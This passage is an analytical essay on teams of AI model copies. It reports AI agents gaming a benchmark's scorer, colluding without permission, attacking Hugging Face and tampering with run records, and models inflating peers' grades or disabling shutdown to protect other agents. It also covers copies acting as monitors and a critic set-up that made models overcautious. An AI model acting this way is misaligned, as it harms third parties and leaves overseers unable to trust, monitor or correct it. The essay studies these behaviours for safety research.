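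The fixed budget explains much of this. Each trial had only about 4,800 reasoning tokens on average, which a team had to divide among its members. Someone with enough computing power can give every copy a full budget, as Anthropic did in its research product. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. When asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, the group found them by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step after another, and failed.

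The subagents were a different model from the leader, so this was not strictly a team of copies. The team also used many more tokens. Anthropic found that, compared with a chat, single agents use about 4 times as many tokens and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On a browsing benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from the extra tokens, and a single agent allowed to use as many might have closed part of the gap. In 2025 the company thought that most coding offered too few separate tasks for such teams, but within a year the best-documented large teams were writing code.

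### Three large building projects

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns human-written code into instructions a computer can run. The copies had no leader. Each one claimed a task by writing a text file, worked on its own version of the code and merged the result into a shared version. In two weeks they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system, although the programs it produces run slowly.

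At first the copies could divide the work easily, because hundreds of separate tests were failing and each copy could pick one. But compiling Linux was a single task, and all 16 copies ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of Linux while the new compiler handled only a random selection of files. If the result failed to run, the fault had to involve those files, so different copies could look for different bugs. GCC therefore let the copies divide the task and also showed them when they had succeeded.

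Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, used a larger team of copies to translate the 535,496 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into Rust. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Within minutes, the copies were disrupting each other with commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes to the shared code. He banned those commands and divided the work among four groups of 16 copies. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days. Most of the eleven-day project went on getting the new code to compile and pass its tests, so even an instant translation would have saved only about two days.

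Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at public prices, for 690 million output tokens and 5.9 billion fresh input tokens. If agents read 8.6 fresh tokens for each one they write, as these figures imply, the estimate of 14,000 copy-years falls to about 1,500.

The largest of the three teams worked at Cursor, a coding software company. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty equal agents sharing a locked task list got only as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. When he removed the locks, the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. They did better when planners created the tasks and workers completed them without consulting each other. Hundreds of agents organized this way wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. This is the company's own account, and lines of code are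 a poor measure of how well a browser works. But the result suggests why the steep curve from Kim and colleagues need not apply to every large group. The agents in that study spent many turns communicating, whereas Cursor's workers rarely had to.

### Can copies check each other?

In principle, a copy of a model can be very useful as a second reviewer. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of the bugs in a program. If their mistakes are independent, the two together miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

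Copies of a model have the same weights and the same training. If that training never taught them that a certain function is unsafe, every copy will probably approve it. Random sampling, different instructions or a different part of the code can make one copy notice what another overlooked, but they can't supply knowledge that none of the copies has. Suppose that no copy can see 150 of the 1,000 bugs, and that each copy misses about 50 of the others, more or less at random. One copy still misses 200 bugs, two together miss about 153, and ten together miss 150.

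A majority vote among copies improves accuracy only when each copy is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of five copies independently has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. On questions the model tends to get wrong, voting therefore makes the system less accurate and makes it look more certain. If the copies always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't affect accuracy.

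In practice, copies do catch errors when they review each other's work. In the Bun project, two more copies reviewed every line. They saw only the changed code, without the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume that it was wrong. One reviewer found that the program would release the same piece of memory twice, in code that had compiled and looked plausible. Yet when the translation was finished, none of it worked, and the copies had about 1,600 compiler errors left to fix. This was partly because Sumner had forbidden them to run the compiler, which was slow, and because some of the errors lay in how the parts fitted together. Still, the compiler, an ordinary program, found in one run errors that the first copy and both reviewers had missed. A list of the bugs that reviewers caught also doesn't show how many they all missed.

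Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that a copy may catch more errors of missing context than errors of calculation. When an orchestrator checked the subagents' work, errors from leaving out relevant context fell from a baseline of 15.8–25.2% to 8.3%, while accumulated calculation errors fell from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. One explanation is that an orchestrator has context that a subagent lacks, but is no better at arithmetic. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation or measure how often agents make the same mistake.

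Using a different model as the checker should help if its training left it with different gaps, but there is little evidence so far. In 13 set-ups that mixed models for web research, teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the stronger model. Debating teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. But these tests measured how many questions a team answered, and a weaker model could still be a useful checker if it noticed things the stronger one missed.

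This matters for safety because developers often want one copy to monitor another or inspect its stored notes. A fresh copy can catch a mistake caused by a misleading note it hasn't read, but is much less likely to catch one that comes from the weights, which it shares. A system with a hundred such monitors may be little better protected against these mistakes than a system with one. It would gain more from a test that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, as the compiler team did from GCC.

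### When numbers bring a new ability

With good notes, a single agent could do nearly everything these teams did, but more slowly. It could make fourteen attempts in a row, or translate Bun's 1,448 files one at a time. At 100 tokens a second, it would need 80 days just to write the 690 million tokens that the Bun team wrote in eleven days. Anthropic likewise reports that running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut the time for complex research by up to 90%.

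The difficulty of the problems the team could solve seems to have depended more on the model than on the number of copies. Carlini had also given earlier Claude models the compiler project. Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 could, but it also reached a limit. New features kept breaking old ones, and the code for one early stage of starting Linux came to more than 60 kilobytes when it had to fit in 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults without full success. He didn't set out to compare one copy with sixteen, so the case is only suggestive, but nothing in these projects looks like a collective turning into a quality superintelligence.

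A group of agents can do work that one agent cannot when many tasks have to happen at the same time. One agent cannot hold 10,000 conversations in the same minute or watch every entrance to a large network at once, no matter how good its notes are.

Deadlines can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent needs an hour to find the faulty payment code in one online shop and steal from it. Working alone, it would take about six weeks to get through a thousand shops, and after the first few thefts the others would probably hear about the fault and fix it. A thousand copies, each no more skilled than the single agent, could rob all the shops in the first hour, before they had time to warn each other.

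## Do copies of a model work for one another?

A thousand copies of a model can rob a thousand shops in the same hour only if they all follow the same plan. A copy's behaviour depends on its instructions and what it has read so far, as well as on the weights it shares with the others, so the copies may follow different plans. Even copies with nominally the same goal can become rivals.

### Shared aims and selfish ones

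Suppose every copy of a model aims for the payment fault to be fixed. This aim is impersonal: it doesn't matter which copy fixes the fault, so once one succeeds, every copy's aim is met. Now suppose every copy aims to be the one that fixes the fault. This aim is self-regarding. Its wording is the same in each copy, but "I" refers to a different run each time, so at most one copy can succeed. Two people who both want the last seat on a train share a desire in this sense, and they compete because of it.

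Developers may not know whether a model aims for the task to get done or aims to do well itself. If they score every run separately, agents with either aim will behave alike as long as each works alone. They will behave differently only when helping another copy would make the helper do worse itself.

Prompts can also give copies opposing goals. The shop and its supplier might use the same model to negotiate a price, with the shop telling its copy to push the price down and the supplier telling its copy to push it up. Copies can interfere with each other even when they share an impersonal aim, as the compiler-writing copies did when they overwrote each other's fixes.

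In a 2010 paper on brain emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce a particular human brain, Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought such groups could be better at overriding human values, but also at solving problems that need wide cooperation. His argument relies on selection as well as on the copies' likeness, because groups whose members make sacrifices do better and so become more common. Something similar could happen with AI models if developers keep the ones that work best in teams.

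### Cooperation without messages

Copies with selfish aims might still cooperate, even if they can't communicate. Suppose the developer separately questions two copies that have each broken a rule. Each copy cares only about its own score and can either stay silent or report the other.

| | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 3 points | 0 points |
| **Report** | 5 points | 1 point |

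This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Here, cooperating means staying silent, although the developer would much prefer a report.

If both copies aimed to maximize their combined score, there would be no dilemma. They get 6 points in total if both stay silent, 5 if one reports, and 2 if both report, so staying silent gives a higher total whatever the other copy does.

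For selfish copies, the answer depends on how one thinks about choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that one would be most pleased to learn one had chosen. Since the other copy runs on the same weights, a copy's own choice is evidence about what the other will do. If the two choose alike with probability *q*, whichever option the first one takes, its expected scores are

- stay silent: 3*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 3*q*
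- report: 1*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*.

Silence is better when 3*q* > 5 − 4*q*, which means *q* > 5/7, or about 71%. At *q* = 0.9, silence is worth 2.7 points and reporting 1.4.

This step fails under causal decision theory, where only an act's effects matter, because one copy's silence doesn't cause the other's. Let *p* be the chance that the other copy stays silent, which is the same whatever the first copy does. Silence is then worth 3*p* and reporting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, so reporting is always worth more. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) therefore calls betrayal the dominant action in any single round.

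Defenders of the evidential view reply that pairs of copies who follow it score 3 points each, while pairs who follow the causal view score 1 each. Causal theorists answer that each silent copy could have scored 5, given that its partner also stayed silent. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and a model need not follow either theory.

*q* is easy to overestimate. Suppose a model stays silent 90% of the time, and each copy's choice is an independent random draw. Two copies then match in 82% of cases, well above 5/7. But if a copy already knows the 90% figure, it learns nothing new about the other from its own choice. The other has a 90% chance of staying silent either way, so reporting is worth 4.6 points and silence 2.7, even on the evidential view. A copy can learn about the other from its own choice only if it doesn't yet know its own tendencies. If it thinks the model is equally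 likely to stay silent 95% of the time or 5% of the time, choosing silence should raise its estimate of the chance that the other is silent from 50% to about 90%.

The copies don't need to communicate to coordinate in this way, so a developer can't prevent it by cutting them off from each other. Giving them different prompts or notes would weaken the coordination, because they would be less likely to make the same choices.

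### Does it matter that the partner is a copy?

Two copies of a model may cooperate in an experiment only because the model cooperates with everyone. To find out whether being copies matters, researchers have to compare how much the model cooperates with a copy and with other partners.

Models differ widely in how often they cooperate with partners in general. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size or reasoning ability did. If the choices are independent, two players with Opus 4.6's rate would both cooperate in about half of games (0.715² ≈ 0.51), even without any special loyalty to each other. Two with GPT-5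 Nano's rate would both defect in about 97% of games, so copies of a model can also reliably work against each other.

In repeated games, a selfish player has another motive to cooperate, because its partner may then cooperate later. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses the payoffs in the table above in ten-round games. Four models play against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or repeating the opponent's last move, and against a second agent with a matching set-up. The fixed strategies help to show how a model responds to a particular pattern of play. To isolate the effect of playing against a copy, the experiment would also need games against a different language model that plays in much the same way.

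A more direct test changes only what a model is told about its partner. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a repeated public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. They told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself. The label significantly changed how much the models cooperated. But Long and Teplica warn that such effects could raise or lower cooperation in real systems, so a model that recognises its copies won't necessarily favour them.

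In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave models a score for how similar their partner was to them. High scores could induce cooperation, though models varied drastically in how they responded. The kind of data behind the score made little or no difference. That is odd if the models were reasoning evidentially, treating their own choice as evidence of their partner's, because similarity on unrelated questions should be weaker evidence of how a partner will play the game. The models also tended to rate themselves as highly similar to another model after reading its chain of thought. A model that reasons evidentially might therefore apply that reasoning well beyond its own copies.

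### Protecting a peer

In these games, the partner can usually gain or lose only points. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would protect another AI from being shut down. In some scenarios, the model had to grade another agent's work, knowing that a low mark would get that agent shut down. In others, it was moving or deleting files on a server that also held the other agent's weights.

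Researchers led by Dawn Song tested eight models, and all of them sometimes protected the other agent. They inflated its marks, switched off the shutdown mechanism or tried to save a copy of its weights. Some behaved better when they thought people were watching. The rates of protection were higher for peers with a record of cooperating and reached 99% in some cases, but models also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. Song told Fortune that the prompt didn't mention protecting peers (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). The models learned about the relationship from documents they came across while working.

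To a developer who uses one model to check another, this looks like collusion, although the two agents make no agreement. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the original study's models, supports the main finding. Most trends went in the same direction, but the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points.

The replication also added a control that kept the same history of working together but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark. Across four models, there was no significant difference between protecting the AI and protecting the person. With about 50 runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small difference, and it didn't compare a copy with a different model. Still, the result counts against the idea that AI systems are especially loyal to other AI systems. The models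 may simply be reluctant to harm a colleague, human or AI.

That motive would be more sympathetic, but an overseer would still get a false score. The result also suggests that using another company's model as the checker wouldn't reliably solve the problem.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the largest known case of agents working together without permission, and it was not part of an experiment on cooperation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from about 1,300 records of agents' runs and a copy of the agents' messages to one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

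On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The agents were meant to work in isolation. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the specified way, so many of the agents had an impossible task.

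Some of the stuck agents started looking for ways to cheat and noticed signs of one another on an internal service they all used. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files.

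The agents soon found a general way to work out the flag for any task, but most of them held back from relying on it. They had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that a scorer would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days on projects to get past this check, although as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI never ran it.

**Division of labour.** About ten hours after the board's first message, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all assignments posted on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Other agents led projects of their own, recruited volunteers or maintained shared tools. They developed conventions for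 claiming a resource, pausing work and vetoing a plan. After some cases of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents began to sign messages cryptographically.

In many cases the agents followed these conventions sensibly, but coordination sometimes broke down. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work after it had asked everyone to wait.

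**Taking risks for the group.** Several projects needed experiments that could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One agreed to a test that might crash its run and promised to report back, but sent no further messages. The others then warned everybody not to repeat the test. Another promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours, but relented after a recruiter argued that the result would "save hundreds". It probably ran the experiment, though the investigators could not confirm this.

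Not every agent was willing to risk its own task for the others. The agent that first proposed a way to learn about the scorer for the others' benefit planned to try it during its own submission. Minutes before submitting, it called off the trial because it decided the risk was too high.

**Results beyond one agent.** Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the milestones that the group of agents reached. One reason is that an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so only the agents still running can use what the scoring reveals. They add that the difficulty of some milestones is hard to judge. The group had not found a general way past the scorer by 13 July, and it is unclear how much of the coordination was helpful and how much was a distraction.

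Some agents hoped that Hugging Face held information about the scorer or records of earlier attempts at similar tasks. On 10 July, one of them obtained working credentials for the site and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from one of the company's servers. After another agent confirmed the finding, hundreds dropped their other projects. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined the attack. In all, about 700 agents took part, working on different parts of the attack under several coordinators.

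By early on 12 July, the agents had reached private databases and code. Then a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven leading coordinators, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Many agents had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

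### How far to trust the account

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could investigate, agreed with them on seven questions, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

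The investigators' final set of records covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and the agents had tampered with parts of about 7% of those records. There was far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it, although Sol was one of the models that had taken part. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. People worry about similar situations in AI oversight generally, and here a model was judging the conduct of its own copies.

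One reader on a forum for AI safety research called the investigating team much too small and the scope much too narrow, since the agents had begun earlier and continued after 13 July. Another argued that an investigation whose subject can edit the report should not count as independent. However, OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them much more complete records when they pointed out gaps. Despite these limits, direct evidence supports the number of messages and the course of events fairly well, but the agents' reasons for helping one another are much harder to establish.

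### Why did the agents help one another?

Sol sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several, and the investigators did not have time to check the sorting carefully.

| Reason given | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
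| Infrastructure or credentials the group could share | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

A shared interest explains much of this. The stuck agents all needed a way past the same imagined check, and any general solution would work for all of them. Telling others about a discovery took almost no effort, and they might reply with an improvement. If this explanation is right, even entirely selfish agents had reason to use the board.

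But if the agents were selfish, we would also expect them to leave the dangerous work to others. Suppose 300 agents are stuck, and one of them, which still has a 10% chance of passing, can run an experiment that ends its own run but gives each of the others an extra 1% chance. Volunteering would lose the agent 0.10 expected passes and gain the others 299 × 0.01 = 2.99. This is worthwhile for an agent that cares about how many agents pass, but not for one that cares only about passing its own task. The investigators found many agents taking such risks and noticed no free-riding, though agents tended to prefer work that would also help with their own task.

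The sacrifices may have been smaller than they sound. Many volunteers had little budget left or thought that seeing the flag had already disqualified them. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," one of them wrote. If an agent thinks it has almost no chance of passing, even a weak inclination to help is enough to make it volunteer, so these cases can't show how much an agent would give up when it still had a real chance of passing.

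The agents do seem to have been inclined to help one another. They often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective". This fits the experiments on protecting peers, in which models did unrequested favours for agents they had worked with. But only 21 of the 100 agents mentioned help or reciprocity when joining the attack, so this inclination was probably not the main reason most of them took part.

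Training could have produced this inclination. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent trained to do its share of a team's work might do so whenever it finds what looks like a team, even if nobody has authorised it. Wijk and colleagues could not examine this, because the training was out of scope.

Some agents may also have treated messages on the board as instructions. A quarter of the sampled agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and one that was about to risk its run wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." That sounds more like obedience than generosity. A model receives its user's request and another agent's message as text in the same context window, and in *Agents of Chaos* an agent followed rules that an outsider had planted. A developer could reduce this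 obedience by teaching agents to ignore orders from unknown senders, without making them less helpful to colleagues.

None of these explanations requires the agents to be copies. About 95% of the agents were runs of one internal research model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and about 5% were runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models took part, so identical weights can't be the whole explanation. Identical weights also weren't enough to make agents take part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and only about 1,200 joined the board, although many of the others may never have found it. When agents on the board spoke of "exact duplicates", they meant agents with the same task. They formed teams on that basis, and nothing in the report suggests that they checked whether a partner had the same weights.

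Being copies probably still helped the agents work together. They often understood very terse messages at once, and the investigators suggest this may be because they were runs of the same or similar models with similar tasks. They also had the same ideas independently. Two message boards started within about five hours of each other, and two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. If training had inclined one run of the research model to join such a group, it had probably inclined thousands of others to join too.

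Researchers could test these explanations by giving an agent the same messages while changing one thing at a time: whether the sender is a copy, a different model or a person, whether the sender asks or orders, whether the solution would help the agent itself, and how much the agent would lose by helping. Only OpenAI could run this experiment on the model behind most of the attack, and it would need to switch that model back on to do so.

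## Do safety tests of the bare model hold for the whole system?

A tester who questioned one of OpenAI's agents alone before July 2026 would probably have learned little about how 1,200 of them would behave on a shared message board. Yet in many safety tests, testers put short questions to a bare model and treat its answers as evidence about any system that later contains it. They assume that a model that behaves well alone will also behave well as part of a larger system.

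The assumption that safety tests of the bare model hold for the whole system concerns the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, rather than what it can do. Careful testers already use scaffolds to bring out dangerous abilities, but they less often check whether a scaffold also changes how readily the model flatters, misleads or goes along with a harmful plan.

### Answers and actions

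Most tests of propensities are questionnaires. Testers describe a situation in a few lines, usually offer a fixed list of actions, and score the model's choice. In one item from the TrustLLM test, the model is given the role of a babysitter who can either expose a child to something lethal or keep the child safe.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to the safety of AI agents. They find that a model in a scaffold differs from the same model answering a questionnaire in what it reads, what it can do, how its surroundings respond and how the system processes information. A good questionnaire result carries over to the agent only if the model behaves the same way despite these differences. They call this assumption "scaffold-generalization".

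Suppose an AI company uses an agent internally and plans to replace its weights tomorrow. In a questionnaire about this situation, the model would read that it was about to be replaced and could secretly copy itself, then answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would. The real agent would learn of the replacement from an email about the new version, received among unrelated messages, and nobody would mention copying. It would have to work out that the email concerned its own weights and that it had the access to do something about it, and it would act by running commands.

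A model may also predict its own behaviour badly. The shop's repair agent might have said that it would always ask before deleting customer records, yet it deleted the refund entries without asking. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young see a problem with the same structure in current alignment training.

One can reply that every choice an agent makes begins as the model's response to some text, and the scaffold only carries out that response. If testers gave the bare model the real emails, files and tool descriptions instead of a four-line summary, its output would be the agent's next action. On this view, the argument is an objection only to short questions, not to testing the bare model. Short questions can also serve as a screen, since a model that picks the harmful option even there gives testers reason to worry.

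I find the reply convincing for a single step, but the input to an agent's ninetieth call contains its previous actions and their results, which testers can't write without running the agent. So a questionnaire that is realistic enough would be a test of the augmented system.

We don't yet know how well a model's short answers predict its long-run conduct. Psychologists accept a questionnaire about extraversion only if people who score high on it also behave in an extraverted way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young want the same standard for AI, and they concede that the evidence is preliminary and the question open. The July attack is at least a warning, because many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

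### The same questions in four set-ups

Even a small change in how testers run a benchmark can change the result. In late 2024, government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different scores. They traced the difference to how their software read the answers and how many tokens it allowed. David Gringras writes in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* that this led him to study how scaffolds affect safety scores.

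Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models the same questions in four set-ups:

- **Direct.** The bare model answers in one call.
- **ReAct loop.** The model can also use a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the text of the question.
- **Critic.** A second copy looks for unsafe, biased, flattering or false statements in the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
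- **Map-reduce.** The model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls ("workers") answer them, and a last call (the "reducer") combines their answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ has 800 questions about social bias, and TruthfulQA has 817 about popular misconceptions. Another 500 test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The last 500, from XSTest and OR-Bench, test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Six models answered all 2,617 questions in four set-ups, giving 62,808 answers. Gringras excluded 2,696 of these, mostly because 2,000 of the sycophancy answers came from the wrong version of Gemini, and kept 60,112. He had registered his main hypotheses in advance, along with a rule that differences within 2 percentage points would count as too small to matter.

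The bare models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time. The rate was 75.1% with the ReAct loop and 75.0% with the critic, both within the 2-point margin. With map-reduce it was 68.6%, 7.3 points lower than the bare models, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

"Safe" means something different on each benchmark, and on TruthfulQA it means correct. Map-reduce lowered the score most on TruthfulQA, from 83.5% to 64.2%. Because TruthfulQA supplies 817 of the 2,617 questions, this 19.3-point fall takes about 6 points off the average, so most of the measured loss of safety is a loss of accuracy. On the refusal benchmark, map-reduce raised the score by 8.4 points, although Llama 4 also became less likely to refuse requests that it should refuse.

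The average also hides large differences between models. The last three columns of the table give the change from the bare model in percentage points. Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy.

| Model | Safe answers, bare model | ReAct loop | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
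| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed two models' scores in opposite directions. The share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted flattery fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% when it answered directly to 32.2% with map-reduce. Llama 4's share rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average across all models changed by only 0.4 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that map-reduce made no difference.

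The sub-questions may explain part of the difference. In these items, the user gives personal details and opinions before asking for the model's view. When the sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, the system's final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% when they did not. Opus repeated such details in about half of its items and Llama in about a quarter. Splitting a question might therefore reduce a model's sycophancy by leaving out details that would have prompted it. However, this is only a correlation, and the reducer still sees everything the user wrote.

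### Where the answer options went

To find out why map-reduce did so badly, Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 runs. Multiple-choice options appeared in 75 of the questions that went into the splitting step, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of the 148 to the second and 5 of the 125 to the third. Almost all the workers therefore received a fragment of a question without any answer options. The reducer did receive the options, but it had to choose among them using the workers' notes.

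Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt and ran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA again.

| Model | Safe answers out of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
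| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For Opus, map-reduce lost 32 safe answers and the options brought back 29 of them. For Llama, they brought back none of 15.

Two other comparisons suggest that the damage comes from losing information rather than from using several calls. When three workers all received the full question and another call combined their answers, the scores barely changed. Gringras also ran 50 bias questions with DeepSeek through LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents. Accuracy fell by 4 points with LangChain's version of map-reduce, in which the workers see the original question as well as their own part, and by 28 points with his own version. One design choice can therefore make a large difference to the safety scores of two systems called "map-reduce".

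According to the earlier summary, "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". The October 2026 revision of the paper is rightly more cautious. Restoring the options also changes the worker's prompt in other ways, and it left most or all of the loss unexplained for GPT-5.2 and Llama.

### Scores that depend on the question's form

The form of a question affects scores even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the sycophancy score from 33.7% to 53.3%, TruthfulQA from 79.3% to 85.0%, and BBQ from 94.3% to 99.2%, but lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 85.4% to 76.2%. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 with options and Opus 4.6 without them.

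These gaps of roughly 5 to 20 points may come partly from the marking, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key while another language model judged the open answers. The gaps therefore don't show that the models became safer. Missing answer options can't fully explain the map-reduce loss, because TruthfulQA scores rose on open questions but not inside map-reduce. A worker that sees only a fragment is in a worse position than a model that answers a complete open question.

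How answers are marked can change the results a great deal. The earlier summary gave BBQ's multiple-choice score as 83.0%, with a gap of 16.2 points, whereas the revised paper gives 94.3% and a gap of 4.8 points. Gringras also calculated that detecting refusals by keyword search, a common shortcut, would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

The critic also changed the models' behaviour in a way the average score didn't show. Some BBQ questions can be answered from the passage, while for others the right answer is that one can't tell. With a critic, accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but on the answerable ones it fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A gain on TruthfulQA offset much of that drop in the average. The critic seems to have made the models so cautious about bias that they declined to give answers stated in the passage.

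Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the reviewers' instructions. Neutral wording changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six. The wording of instructions inside a scaffold can therefore matter more than the number of steps, and a safety instruction can worsen the behavior it is meant to improve.

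### What the near-zero results leave open

The two scaffolds that stayed within 2 points are the study's best evidence for the assumption that good behaviour carries over, but that evidence is limited. Only 3,517 of 14,441 ReAct runs used a tool, and none could search the web, change a file or keep notes for a later session. In every set-up, the model only answered questions. The scaffold changed how it reached its answers but never let it do what the questions described, so the study doesn't test the gap between answers and actions that worries Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young.

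The benchmarks also use bias, flattery, truthfulness and refusals as proxies. These are easier to score than hidden aims, skill at hacking or help with weapons, none of which Gringras tested. He argues that if even the easier properties vary with format, nobody should assume that the harder ones don't. That is a good reason to test the harder ones, but it doesn't show whether a scaffold would make a dangerous model more or less dangerous.

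Gringras also built most of his test software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested. Excluding Opus's results, the map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 points to 5.6 but remains clear. The software is public, and he asks for an independent team to repeat the work with tools built on another model.

### Teams with something to gain

In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to "AI organizations", teams of agents with different roles and a common goal. The tasks required finished work instead of answers.

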